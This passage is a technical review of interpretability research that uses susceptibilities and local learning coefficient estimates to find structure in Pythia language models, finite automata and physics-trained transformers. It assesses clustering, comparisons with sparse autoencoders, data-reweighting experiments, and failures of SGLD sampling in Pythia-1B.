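Gordon and colleagues switched to Pythia-14M and sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets, 780,000 in all. They measured susceptibilities for 32 components, sampling the weights with RMSProp-SGLD, which had performed best on deep linear networks. They then rescaled the susceptibilities, subtracted each token's average across components, and looked for clusters.

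1. Link each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar susceptibilities, with heavier links between closer tokens.
2. Pick a random token that the search has not yet covered. Rank the tokens around it by how often a random walk that keeps returning to this starting point would visit them.
3. Cut the ranking at the point that gives the group with the lowest conductance, which is the share of its members' link weight that leads outside the group. If the links of a group's members have a total weight of 1,000 and links with a weight of 200 lead outside, the conductance is 0.2.
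4. If the group takes in nearly all the ranked tokens, treat them as part of the dense main body and set them aside. If it has fewer than 20 members, set aside the starting token. Otherwise, record the group as a cluster. Repeat until the search has covered more than 99.9% of the tokens.

The search found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each. They cover at most 64% of the sample, so at least a third of the tokens have no cluster to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description of each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. In most of the 30 clusters sampled at random, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

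Many clusters group tokens by their role. An asterisk belongs to one cluster when it means multiplication and to another when it marks italics. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters correspond to successive parts of a web page's markup, from the opening bracket of a tag to the name in its closing tag. Gordon and colleagues infer that different clusters involve different internal mechanisms. The clusters show that the model's responses distinguish these uses, but the same components could produce two clusters by responding in different proportions.

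### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see whether another method finds the same patterns. These are networks that learn to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of the features respond to a recognisable pattern in text. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer.

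The matching test used up to 30 examples from each cluster, each with about 60 tokens of surrounding text. A feature counted as active on the cluster's token if its value there was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile of its values in that stretch of text. A feature matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature.

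As a baseline, they measured how often each matched feature was active on examples from 20 other random clusters. The rate was below 5% for almost all the features, so they were not active everywhere. Luck could explain few matches, because a feature that passed the threshold in one example in ten would almost never pass it in 24 out of 30, even with about 98,000 features to choose from.

The baseline does not rule out that clusters and features match only because they share a token. Many clusters consist almost entirely of one token, and autoencoders often have features for single tokens. Three clusters of the word "and" all matched the same feature, which suggests that the feature responds to the word but does not distinguish between the clusters. A stricter baseline would use occurrences of the same token outside the cluster. Without it, the match rate is better evidence that both methods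 detect common tokens than that they find the same internal structure.

Half the clusters may have gone unmatched for several reasons. The features came from a different model and from only three of its layers. A cluster can also contain many different tokens, such as a group of prepositions, while the dictionary has a separate feature for each, so no single feature reaches 80%. Some unmatched clusters may reflect structure that the autoencoders missed, or no structure in the model at all. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate.

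The researchers made the comparison in only one direction, from clusters to features. The dictionaries contain far more features than there are clusters, so most features cannot have a cluster of their own. Some features are probably redundant or rarely active, and they built the clusters from 780,000 tokens, a tiny sample compared with what autoencoders are usually trained on. Even so, the 510 clusters are clearly not a complete inventory of what Pythia-14M has learned.

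### Does the shape of the loss matter?

Research on susceptibilities rests on the hypothesis, stated for instance in *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026), that the loss near a trained network's weights implicitly encodes the network's internal structure. That paper uses susceptibilities to look for such structure in noisy versions of Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. Gordon and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Pythia-14M by setting nβ to zero, so that the draws did not depend on the loss and spread equally in every direction around the trained weights. They still computed the covariance between losses in the usual way.

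This random noise gave 288 clusters instead of 510. They were smaller, averaging 567 tokens, and contained a narrower range of tokens. The first axis explained 87% of the variance, up from 71%, because the components had become harder to tell apart. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. Letting the loss guide the draws therefore makes the result more detailed.

The random-noise baseline also produced more than half as many clusters. This may be partly because the usual settings already allow a lot of noise. With nβ at 3 and γ at 300, the loss constrains a direction as strongly as the spring does only if the curvature reaches about 100. In the small transformer, where nβ was 30, a curvature of 10 was enough. Many of the shallower directions in Pythia-14M would then have varied almost as freely as they did in the noise baseline.

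### Larger models of the Pythia family

Gordon and colleagues repeated the measurement on five larger models, using the same tokens.

| Parameters in the model | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

They first tested whether the 510 clusters from the smallest model were also clusters in the larger models. For each larger model, they linked the tokens according to that model's susceptibilities and recalculated the clusters' conductance. It was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens, so the clusters are not specific to the smallest model. Random groups are an easy comparison, however, because they mix unrelated tokens. Groups that share only their final token might also have a conductance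 somewhat below 1.

Gordon and colleagues then searched for clusters directly in each larger model. Most of the patterns they found had already appeared in Pythia-14M, and the total number of clusters fell by about half. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on the same data, has surely not learned fewer patterns, so the search must have missed some. They suggest that sampling becomes harder in larger models, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to many more modes blur the clusters together. At this scale, failing to find a cluster is very weak evidence that the corresponding structure is missing.

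For larger models, Gordon and colleagues suggest applying dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to the susceptibilities themselves. This would let a token belong to several patterns at once, but it would not remove sampling errors in the susceptibilities.

### Measurements without components

For models with more than 1.4 billion parameters, the group's work has mostly used quantities that depend on the whole model. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They had no true values to check the estimates against, so they compared them with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. One compression method was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

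Theory gives a reason to expect a link. Suppose a sender transmits n samples of data by first describing a model and then using it to encode the data. If many nearby weights work almost equally well, the sender can specify the weights less precisely, so the description can be shorter. Urdshals and colleagues proved that, for a suitable code, the extra length compared with the best possible encoding grows as λ · log n to leading order, where λ is the learning coefficient.

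In the experiments, models with higher LLC estimates were generally harder to compress. For quantization, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Because compression does not rely on SGLD, this is useful support for the estimator at a scale where exact checks are impossible. But both quantities change during training, so part of the relationship could reflect a common trend. The comparison also uses estimates for whole models, so it does not show whether estimates for single heads are equally reliable.

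The largest published application of susceptibilities is on a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score possible responses, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. These models often favour long or heavily formatted responses even when a plainer one is better. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues measured how three benchmark losses respond to each pair of responses in the training data. In the benchmark's easy questions, the correct response is longer or more formatted than the wrong one, and in its hard questions the reverse is true. The researchers then reweighted the training pairs to make the model worse on easy questions and better on hard ones, and trained the model again.

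Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and accuracy on the easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The overall score hardly changed. These changes matched the predictions from the susceptibilities, so the first-order calculation can guide a real intervention in a model of this size. The researchers also traced a drop in performance on certain safety questions to a small class of training pairs, and confirmed the cause experimentally.

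The new weights reduced the same bias in related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, without new measurements, and had a partial effect in a model from another family. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights capture something about the data and not just about the model that was measured. This means the method takes less work to use, but also that some of what susceptibilities reveal to an auditor studying what one particular model has learned would be the same for any similar model trained on the same data.

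## Tests in which the structure was known or changed on purpose

Finding a familiar circuit is fairly weak evidence for a method, because the analyst already knows what to look for. Someone who knows about induction heads will recognise them on the second axis of a susceptibility analysis, but would probably also have recognised them if they had appeared on the fourth. Predicting the effect of a change in the training data is a harder test, because the prediction is made before the result is known and can be checked with other methods.

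Researchers can also test a measurement on small artificial systems whose structure they know completely, counting how often it misses a structure and how often it indicates one that isn't there. They can't count these errors in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what it has learned.

### Running the calculation backwards

A response matrix predicts how each component's average excess loss will react to a small shift in the data. In *Patterning*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Wang and Murfet turn this around: they choose a change in the components and calculate which shift in the data should produce it. Write R for the response matrix with components as rows and tokens as columns. A reweighting h of the tokens changes the components by d = R · h, up to a constant factor. The reweighting for a desired change d is then

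h = R⁺ · d

where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R. It gives the smallest reweighting that produces d, or that comes as close as possible if none produces it exactly.

To move the components along one axis of the response matrix, the formula reweights the tokens along the same axis by the desired change divided by the axis's strength. If one axis has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, the same change takes a reweighting a hundred times larger on the weaker axis. The method should therefore work best for structures that already have a clear signal.

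### Speeding up and suppressing the induction circuit

In the small transformer, induction patterns lie at the negative end of the second axis. The formula implies that giving tokens in these patterns more weight in training should promote the induction circuit and giving them less should suppress it. To test this, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on enough text for about 4,000 training steps and scored every token on the axis. In the training loss, they gave tokens scoring below −2 a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, kept a weight of 1 for tokens scoring above 0, and changed the weight gradually in between.

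They trained four models from different random starts at each setting, for about 20,000 steps, so each model saw the text roughly five times. The models with a weight of 1 are a fair baseline because they saw the same repeated text. The researchers identified the induction heads using attention scores from earlier research, which do not depend on susceptibilities.

| Weight on induction-like tokens | Induction heads | Heads' responses to induction patterns | Variance on the second axis (one run each) |
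|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | About a tenth of the baseline | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | Baseline | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier, with higher scores | Rise sooner and end slightly higher | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, with higher scores; often three | Rise sooner and end slightly higher | 2.16% |

The prediction was right in both directions, but it was not very risky, since anyone would expect fewer induction heads after removing repeated text from the training data. The experiment did not include models that applied the new weights to the same number of tokens chosen at random or by a simple search for repeated pairs. It therefore shows that the axis picks out tokens the circuit depends on, but not that finding them required susceptibilities. The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

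The intervention also had side effects. In the suppressed models, responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening delimiters changed somewhat. In a comparison of one run per setting, the baseline had the lowest loss on ordinary text and the suppressed model had the highest.

The suppressed models help test whether a small response means missing structure, because a known circuit failed to form in them for a known reason. Their responses to induction patterns nearly vanished, as expected under that interpretation. But the estimator's shared term would also shrink in a model that predicts repeated text badly. The small values may therefore reflect poor predictions, which a behavioural test would have revealed anyway.

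The share of variance on the second axis is a poor measure of the circuit's strength. It fell by two thirds when the circuit was missing, but it was also lower than in the baseline for models with a weight of 4, which often had the most induction heads.

Wang and Murfet suggest that developers could one day train models under the constraint that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". The induction experiment comes closest to testing this, but it involved a common pattern that is easy to recognise in text.

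### Shrinking one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet also changed the training data without using susceptibilities to choose the change. To stunt the spacing fin, a group of spacing tokens seen in earlier maps, they replaced every run of spaces with a single space, and every run of spaces ending in line breaks with a single line break. They then trained a new model on this text and measured it on the original text. The fin's tokens spread out towards one end of the map and no longer lined up in an orderly way with single spaces and line breaks.

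In the opposite experiment, they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. The map of the resulting model had a new fin, in which tokens were ordered by how many brackets came before them.

The first experiment is more convincing because both models processed the same text and only one had learned from long runs of spaces. In the second, Wang and Murfet drew the map from the altered text, which is full of long runs of brackets. They don't show a map of the original model on that text, so the fin could partly reflect the text instead of what the new model had learned. Each experiment used a single model, and the researchers judged the fins by eye.

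### Choosing between two algorithms

A stricter test used small transformers that classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are wrongly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. When tested on the omitted sequences, a model that checks nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while a model that counts accepts them and scores near 0.

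According to Watanabe's theory, when two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more likely. If ordinary training follows the theory, raising one algorithm's LLC should make that algorithm rarer among trained models. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one algorithm's LLC more than the other's.

1. They took 30 existing models and measured the whole-model susceptibility of each to 1,024 training examples.
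2. They averaged the values over the three models with the highest scores on the omitted sequences (0.91 to 0.92) and over the three with the lowest (0.00 to 0.11), and ranked the examples by the difference.
3. They looked at the extreme examples and described what they had in common. At one end were "almost nested" sequences, correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. At the other were "almost equal" sequences, whose counts differ by two.
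4. They generated about 19,000 new sequences of each kind and put several copies of each into the training data in place of ordinary negative examples.
5. They trained 100 new models on each version of the data, using ten random starts and ten orderings.

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean score on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
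| More almost-nested sequences | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

With extra almost-nested sequences, all 100 models learned to count. The effect was large and happened the way the theory predicted. The researchers also checked the LLCs on 15 of the existing models, and the rise appeared in those that check nesting but not in those that count. They had used five of those 15 models to help choose the sequences, so this check is not fully independent.

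The researchers meant the almost-equal sequences to shift the models towards nesting by making counting more complex. The sequences did shift the models towards nesting, but by making nesting simpler. Since each score lies between 0 and 1, the increase from 0.310 to 0.497 is at least 2.7 standard errors if the 100 runs are independent. The runs are not fully independent, because they share starts and orderings.

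The theory assumes tiny shifts, but Wang and Murfet replaced more than a third of the negative examples for the almost-nested version and removed two thirds for the almost-equal version. They suggest that this mismatch may explain the surprising result. They attribute the difference in strength to rarity, since about 0.5% of random sequences are almost nested and 3.7% are almost equal.

The main gap in the design is again the lack of a suitable control. The experiment compares results only with the original data, so it can't show how much the mix of algorithms would have changed if the added sequences had no difference in susceptibility. The measurements also covered whole models, so they don't show which components carry out either algorithm.

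### Automata whose rules are fully known

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* applies susceptibilities to programs that the researchers could read in full. Most of the experiments use finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. Each one has a start state, an accept state, a reject state and two intermediate states. It reads strings of one to three symbols, made either of the letters A and B or of the digits 0 and 1, and must accept those that contain an A or a 0.

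Each automaton follows fifteen rules, one for each combination of a non-final state and a symbol (or a blank). The researchers checked all 30.5 billion possible sets of rules and found 18,980,499 that give the right answer on all 28 strings. Many of these differ only in rules that no string triggers, and setting those rules to a default left 38,019 automata.

To give the automata a loss surface, the researchers let each rule assign a probability to every possible next state. The loss is the usual negative log probability of the right answer, which is zero for a correct automaton. Each rule is a component and each string is a data point, so every automaton has a 28-by-15 response matrix.

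The researchers asked whether this matrix shows how an automaton uses its intermediate states. Accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states in some automata, while in others they share some of these states.

Suppose that only rejected strings pass through a certain state. An accepted string never triggers that state's rules, so varying one of them leaves the string's loss at zero. The rule's own draws then contribute the same amount c to its susceptibility for every accepted string. The estimator's shared term adds a · b, where a depends only on the rule and b only on the string. Every entry in this block of the matrix therefore has the form

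c + a · b

A table of this form has rank at most 2, meaning it is the sum of at most two simple patterns. The researchers proved that this holds for any automaton with separate paths, and for Turing machines more generally.

The rank test classified all 38,019 automata correctly. At least 29,353 of them have separate paths, and every one of those passed. The proof guaranteed this, because it also covers estimates made from any number of draws. No theorem guarantees that automata with mixed paths fail, but all of them did. In the blocks that exceeded the limit, the third pattern was typically about half as strong as the first, whereas with separate paths it was zero apart from rounding errors.

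The test works because the researchers knew which blocks to examine. They tried all four ways of assigning the two intermediate states to the accepting or the rejecting side. In one block, most automata had rank 2 whether or not their paths were separate, so someone who examined only that block would have wrongly concluded that the paths never mix.

A simple classifier that did not use the theorem did just as well. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the automata, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until they had tested it on all 38,019. It classified every automaton correctly as separate or mixed, compared with 50% accuracy when they shuffled the labels. It also sorted the automata into six degrees of mixing with 99% accuracy, and every error was off by one degree. Many of the automata presumably differ in only one or two rules, so the training data usually included close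 relatives of the automata in the test.

Swapping A with 0 and B with 1 does not change the task, and some automata treat the two alphabets identically. In a second theorem, the researchers proved that swapping the matching rows and columns leaves the exact matrix of such an automaton unchanged. In the estimated matrices, the part that broke this symmetry had a median share of 1.5% for symmetric automata and 18.3% for the others. The researchers report medians for this measure rather than error rates, so it is unclear how often it would misclassify an automaton.

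Sampling noise could have affected these results. The researchers compared their sampler with a slower standard method on one automaton. The two methods agreed closely when the penalty that keeps draws near the trained rules was weaker, but not at the strength used in the experiments, where the researchers consider the comparison uninformative. The results also depended on the inverse temperature β, since at low values some automata with slightly mixed paths lay inside the cluster of those with separate paths and moved out only as β rose to about 17.

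### What zero means for an automaton

If none of the 28 strings triggers a rule, varying that rule alone never raises the loss, and its susceptibility is exactly zero for every string. One of the example automata never uses its intermediate states, and the susceptibilities for those states' rules are all exactly zero, correctly indicating that the automaton doesn't use those rules.

However, the zero covers only the 28 strings. Suppose an automaton enters its first intermediate state only after reading a B. Its rule for reading a 1 in that state never runs, because no string mixes letters and digits. The rule determines what happens to the string "B1", but its susceptibility is exactly zero whatever it does. It could affect the measurements only indirectly, when draws that change other rules trigger it. The researchers removed such differences from their experiments by resetting the unused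 rules, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the method can detect behaviour that the test inputs never trigger.

They also worked out an example by hand in which susceptibilities detect something that the Hessian does not. An automaton reads A, AA or AAA, padded with blanks to three symbols. On each A it should move to the accept state, but with probability w it fails to leave the start state. A blank corrects any earlier failure, so only AAA can end in the wrong state, with probability w³. If the loss is the average squared error probability, it is proportional to w⁶, which has no curvature at w = 0, so judging by the Hessian alone, w would appear to have no effect.

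When the three strings are equally common and β is large, the susceptibility is about −1/(3β²) for AAA and +1/(6β²) for each of the other two. The sign identifies the string on which the fault shows, since it is negative for that string and positive for the two whose outcomes w cannot affect.

These exact results depend on hard rules, which a string either triggers or doesn't. An attention head affects nearly every token at least slightly, so in a transformer the third pattern would be small instead of zero, and someone would have to choose a cutoff.

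### Networks trained on physical systems

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* covers an intermediate case, in which the researchers understood the data completely but not the trained network. In the first experiment, a transformer with 15 million parameters learned to predict 16 by 16 grids one site at a time, from the bottom row upwards. Each site was either filled or empty, and the training data contained only grids with a connected path of filled sites from bottom to top. The density, the probability of filling a site before this selection, ranged from 0.35 to 0.6.

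The researchers measured how the loss at each density responds to a small change in density. The response of the total loss mostly showed that the model fitted the middle of the range best. When they counted only the loss at critical sites, which must be filled for the path to reach the top, the response was positive at every density and larger at lower ones. They concluded that sparse grids are better for learning about paths.

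To test this, they trained new models on data biased towards low or high densities. They gave each model the bottom half of a grid, let it fill in the top half, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Models learned to complete paths faster when their training grids were sparser. Three measurements that take less compute indicated this result less clearly. The loss had no consistent trend with density, the size of its gradient was noisy, and a comparison of two gradients ranked the densities consistently but changed sign twice while the model was learning about paths.

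Both responses fell towards zero during training, even as the model became better at completing paths. The researchers interpreted the fall in the total response as a sign that the model had learned to fit every density well. This kind of susceptibility can therefore be near zero late in training even when the model has fully learned a skill.

In the second experiment, a transformer with 433,000 parameters learned to predict the motion of 64 discs falling and colliding in a box. Information passes between discs only through the attention heads, so any handling of collisions must involve those heads. The researchers measured the response to giving more weight to states with large collision forces, once for all the attention heads together and once for the whole model.

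The heads' response was positive early in training and switched quickly to negative when the error on colliding discs fell fastest. The whole model's response stayed flat throughout, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the new skill.

The heads' response changed sign, so it must also have passed through zero, at about the time the model was learning to handle collisions. Before that, when the model lacked the skill, the response was positive. In this network, a response of zero therefore indicated neither the presence of the skill nor its absence.

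The evidence from the discs is a match in timing, and there was no retraining experiment like the one for the grids. The researchers chose the sampler's settings by checking that the loss was stable, without looking at the susceptibilities, but they did not systematically test how much the results depend on those settings.

### Which errors each study could reveal

A test of detection needs a structure that is certainly there, and a test of absence needs a system that certainly lacks it.

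| Study | Detection of present structure | Correct report of absent structure |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Murfet, induction | Yes, in models with one to three induction heads | Partly, in four models where the circuit barely formed; poor predictions could explain the small responses |
| Wang and Murfet, parentheses | Yes, for whole models | Partly; the LLC hardly changed in models that count, but the researchers give no error rate |
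| Wang and Murfet, fins | Yes, by eye, in one model | Yes, by eye, in one model |
| *Interpretability for Turing Machines* | Yes, with no errors for separate or mixed paths | Yes, with no errors, but only for rules and paths on the 28 test strings |
| *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* | Yes, for the attention heads; the whole-model value missed the collision skill | No; the only cases without the skill are early checkpoints of the same network |

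## An independent comparison with a known circuit in Pythia-1B

Researchers can't read a language model in full, as they can a finite automaton. The next best option is to find one circuit in the model by other means, then check whether the shape of the loss identifies the same components. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) did this in November 2026 with Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. Theirs is the most detailed test of the refined LLC so far by researchers who had no part in developing it. They did not test susceptibilities.

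### A circuit found by interventions alone

The model reads a string of nested brackets of up to four types, such as "( [ ] { } )". The model has to predict which closing bracket comes next wherever the next token is one. A simple program can do this with a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open with the most recent on top, so the researchers know the correct value of every intermediate quantity at every position.

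Pythia-1B has only partly learned this skill. The correct closing bracket is its most probable next token at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each component in turn. They also started from a heavily ablated model and restored components until it had recovered 80% of its normal preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. With these results, attention patterns and path patching, they assigned 26 components to five stages:

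1. The MLP and all eight heads of the first layer encode the current token.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next few layers update the stack.
3. Five later heads read the type of the last open bracket.
4. The MLP in layer 11 turns this type into the matching closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

To check the second stage, they estimated 24 directions in the model's running record that encode the stack, and erased them from the outputs of the components that write the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Erasing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit is therefore a good reference for testing another method, although it does not explain everything the model does with brackets.

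### Splitting the estimate into a Fisher part and a quartic part

Ji and colleagues change one component's weights and use the divergence from the trained model's predictions as the loss. They express each weight change relative to the typical weight size in the same matrix, so a change of 0.1 means a tenth of that size.

Suppose every weight in a component moves by a random amount of typical size r. The average rise in the loss is then

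A · r² + B · r⁴ + smaller terms

Odd powers of r cancel because each random move is as likely as its opposite. A is half the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. B is the quartic coefficient, which is positive if the loss tends to rise faster than a parabola and negative if it flattens out.

With a single weight u and a loss of ½u² + u⁴, A is 1/2 and B is 3. At r = 0.1, the Fisher part is 0.005 and the quartic part is 0.0003. At r = 0.5, they are 0.125 and 0.1875, so the quartic part is larger. A researcher can isolate B by measuring the average rise at r and at r/2, then subtracting four times the rise at r/2 from the rise at r. The Fisher parts cancel, leaving ¾ · B · r⁴.

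The LLC estimate has the same two parts. For a quadratic loss, the formula depends on the sampler's settings only through the ratio s = nβ/γ. When s is small, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. When s is large, it approaches half the number of directions with curvature well above 1/s. This count of constrained directions is closer to the exact LLC than the Fisher trace is.

The researchers measured only within a region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Among other limits, the loss could change by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most two percentage points. At r = 0.1, the quartic part typically added 0.65% to the average rise. At s = 10,000, it made up about 0.03% of the LLC estimate. Near this model's trained weights, the curvatures therefore account for almost all of the estimate.

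The count also did not level off. It rose about fourfold with each of the last two tenfold increases in s up to a million, and faster beyond that, although in theory the estimate should approach a fixed value, the LLC, as nβ grows. The curvatures have no gap between large and negligible values, so increasing s keeps adding directions to the count. The number of constrained directions in these components is therefore meaningful only at a stated value of s.

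### Ranking components in the finished model

For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues used a sampler that rejects some of its moves to correct its errors. They compared each component's LLC estimate with how much the model's predictions changed when they set that component's output to zero. The rank correlation was 0.64 across all 144 components, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads. At the settings used, the LLC estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so calculating the trace directly would have produced nearly the same ranking.

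On brackets in natural text, the correlation with ablation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was −0.18. The researchers had not identified the circuit on such text, but it is still relevant there, since erasing the stack directions lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. The natural-text sample is small, with 177 scored positions compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings.

The correlations also depend on how the random changes to the weights are scaled. When the researchers gave every weight changes of the same absolute size instead of the same relative size, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on artificial strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. This scaling affects the estimated LLC but not the exact LLC. The 0.16 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the loss geometry and the circuit disagree on natural text, and neither 0.64 nor 0.16 is a fixed property of the model.

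### Following the components through training

To detect a mechanism as it forms, developers would need a measure that changes when a component's role changes. Ji and colleagues tested for this by comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for changes in the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table shows the median rank correlation between changes in each measure and changes in ablation effects.

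| Measure | Own ablation effect, all components | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, other 118 | Median ablation effect across the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions (s = 1,000,000) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | – |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares, although its results in the earlier columns look good. The last column shows that its changes matched the typical ablation effect across the model almost as well as they matched the component's own effect. They correlated less with the effect of another component chosen at random, at 0.26, so the trace does carry some information about the individual component.

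The trace can also change because of weights outside the component. For 33 components, the researchers built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. Only 21% of the change in the trace came from the component's own weights, while 44% came from weights later in the network and 35% from weights earlier in it. Late in training, the traces rose even though changes in the components' own weights would typically have lowered them. A rising coefficient therefore does not show that the component itself has learned something.

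The count is more specific to each component, but it barely tracks the circuit's growth. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components gain influence mainly along directions that the data already constrain. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a weight and then by a fixed factor. Doubling the factor doubles the effect of removing the component, but the data still constrain just one direction. A measure close to the exact LLC could therefore miss a mechanism that grows from weak to strong.

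The gain Fisher measures the curvature of the loss as the component's whole output grows or shrinks by a small percentage. Its near-perfect agreement with ablation is expected because zero ablation shrinks the same output by 100%. The gain Fisher doesn't require sampling weights, so it is an attractive alternative for ranking components, but its agreement with ablation is not evidence for the LLC.

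### Eight heads that share a job

The eight heads of the first layer can partly replace one another. At step 32,000, ablating all eight lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80. Ablating them one at a time gave changes that summed to only 0.08, or 0.46 using absolute values. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the sum of the single effects was 1.33.

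Ji and colleagues summed the heads' Fisher traces and found a correlation of 0.03 between changes in this sum and changes in the joint ablation effect. They contrast this with a correlation of 0.71 for the sum of the single ablation effects, but that figure uses a different measure of harm. When both comparisons use the loss of preference for the correct bracket, the correlation with the summed single effects is 0.22. The 95% intervals around 0.22 and 0.03 overlap widely, so the experiment shows that the summed trace did not track the heads' importance as a group, but it does not show that the trace tracked the sum of their single effects much better.

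Estimating the heads' LLC jointly would hardly have revealed their redundancy. At step 32,000, the joint estimate was 1.80, about 2% below the sum of the eight separate estimates, 1.84. The gap had grown to 5.8% by the end of training, when the heads were much less redundant according to the ablation test.

The researchers had slightly more success with pairs of components. They measured how changing one component's output alters the model's response to changing the other's. Across training, this measure correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 with the part of the joint ablation effect that single ablations and a simplified model could not explain, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. The correlation held on three new sets of strings, but it is weak, and the researchers needed the known circuit to choose the pairs.

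### How far SGLD moves the weights

None of the results so far used SGLD, but Ji and colleagues also ran it on every component at every checkpoint, with a very weak spring and an nβ of only 1.77. They examined 24 cases closely, covering five components and the full model at four checkpoints. By the end of a run, the typical weight had moved 4.8 times the usual size of the weights in its matrix. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that guessing uniformly among all tokens would give.

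Those settings were unusually loose, so the researchers repeated the 24 cases with settings from the DevInterp library. They used a spring strength of 100, an nβ of 636 or 1,700, and two step sizes. The weights still moved by 3.0 or 6.9 times their usual size, depending on the step size, and no run ended inside the region where predictions are preserved.

The estimates were also mostly negative, with a median of −172 at the smaller step size and an nβ of 636. At each step, the noise moved the weights more than the loss gradient did, but the gradient was consistent enough to train the model on the bracket strings. For the full model, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists this problem as a known pitfall of LLC estimation and links it to a weak spring, a high nβ and a small step size.

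A stronger spring does not solve the problem. Holding the weights within about 5% of their usual size would require a strength of about 700,000, and the draws would then spread around the trained weights with almost no influence from the loss. Ji and colleagues conclude that researchers should fix the permitted region in advance and reject draws that leave it.

Part of this failure is specific to the test. Pythia-1B had never specialised in artificial brackets, so further training could easily improve it on them, and an estimate on ordinary training text would be less likely to turn negative. The team also used plain SGLD, not the RMSProp version that Hitchcock and Hoogland found more reliable. The distance the weights moved is harder to dismiss, because the noise and the spring mostly determined it and the data had little effect.

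### What the SGLD estimate did pick up

Draws that ruin the model's predictions could still contain information about the network. During training, the model comes to represent how far back the last unmatched opening bracket is. Ji and colleagues tracked this with a probe, a linear formula that estimates the distance from the running record after the first two layers. Across checkpoints, the SGLD estimates from their full sweep had a median correlation of 0.46 with the probe's accuracy, after the usual adjustments. The median correlation was −0.23 for the Fisher trace, 0.13 for the gain Fisher, 0.09 for the count and 0.06 for the quartic coefficient.

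This result favours the SGLD estimate, but the correlation between changes at neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimate followed the slow course of learning and did not mark when the record formed. The probe also gives one curve for the whole model, so matching it does not show which component is responsible. SGLD adds noise of a fixed size, which disturbs small weights proportionally more than large ones, so the size of the weights could explain part of the link. With a similar set of adjustments, the correlation fell to 0.24 on strings with two types of bracket.

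A second test did compare individual components. The researchers ablated 27 early components one at a time and retrained the probe to see how much information about the distance was lost. At the final checkpoint, the amount lost correlated at 0.59 with the SGLD estimate and at 0.45 with the component's ablation effect on bracket prediction. Over all twelve checkpoints, the median correlations were 0.25 and 0.28, so the SGLD estimate's advantage did not hold throughout training.

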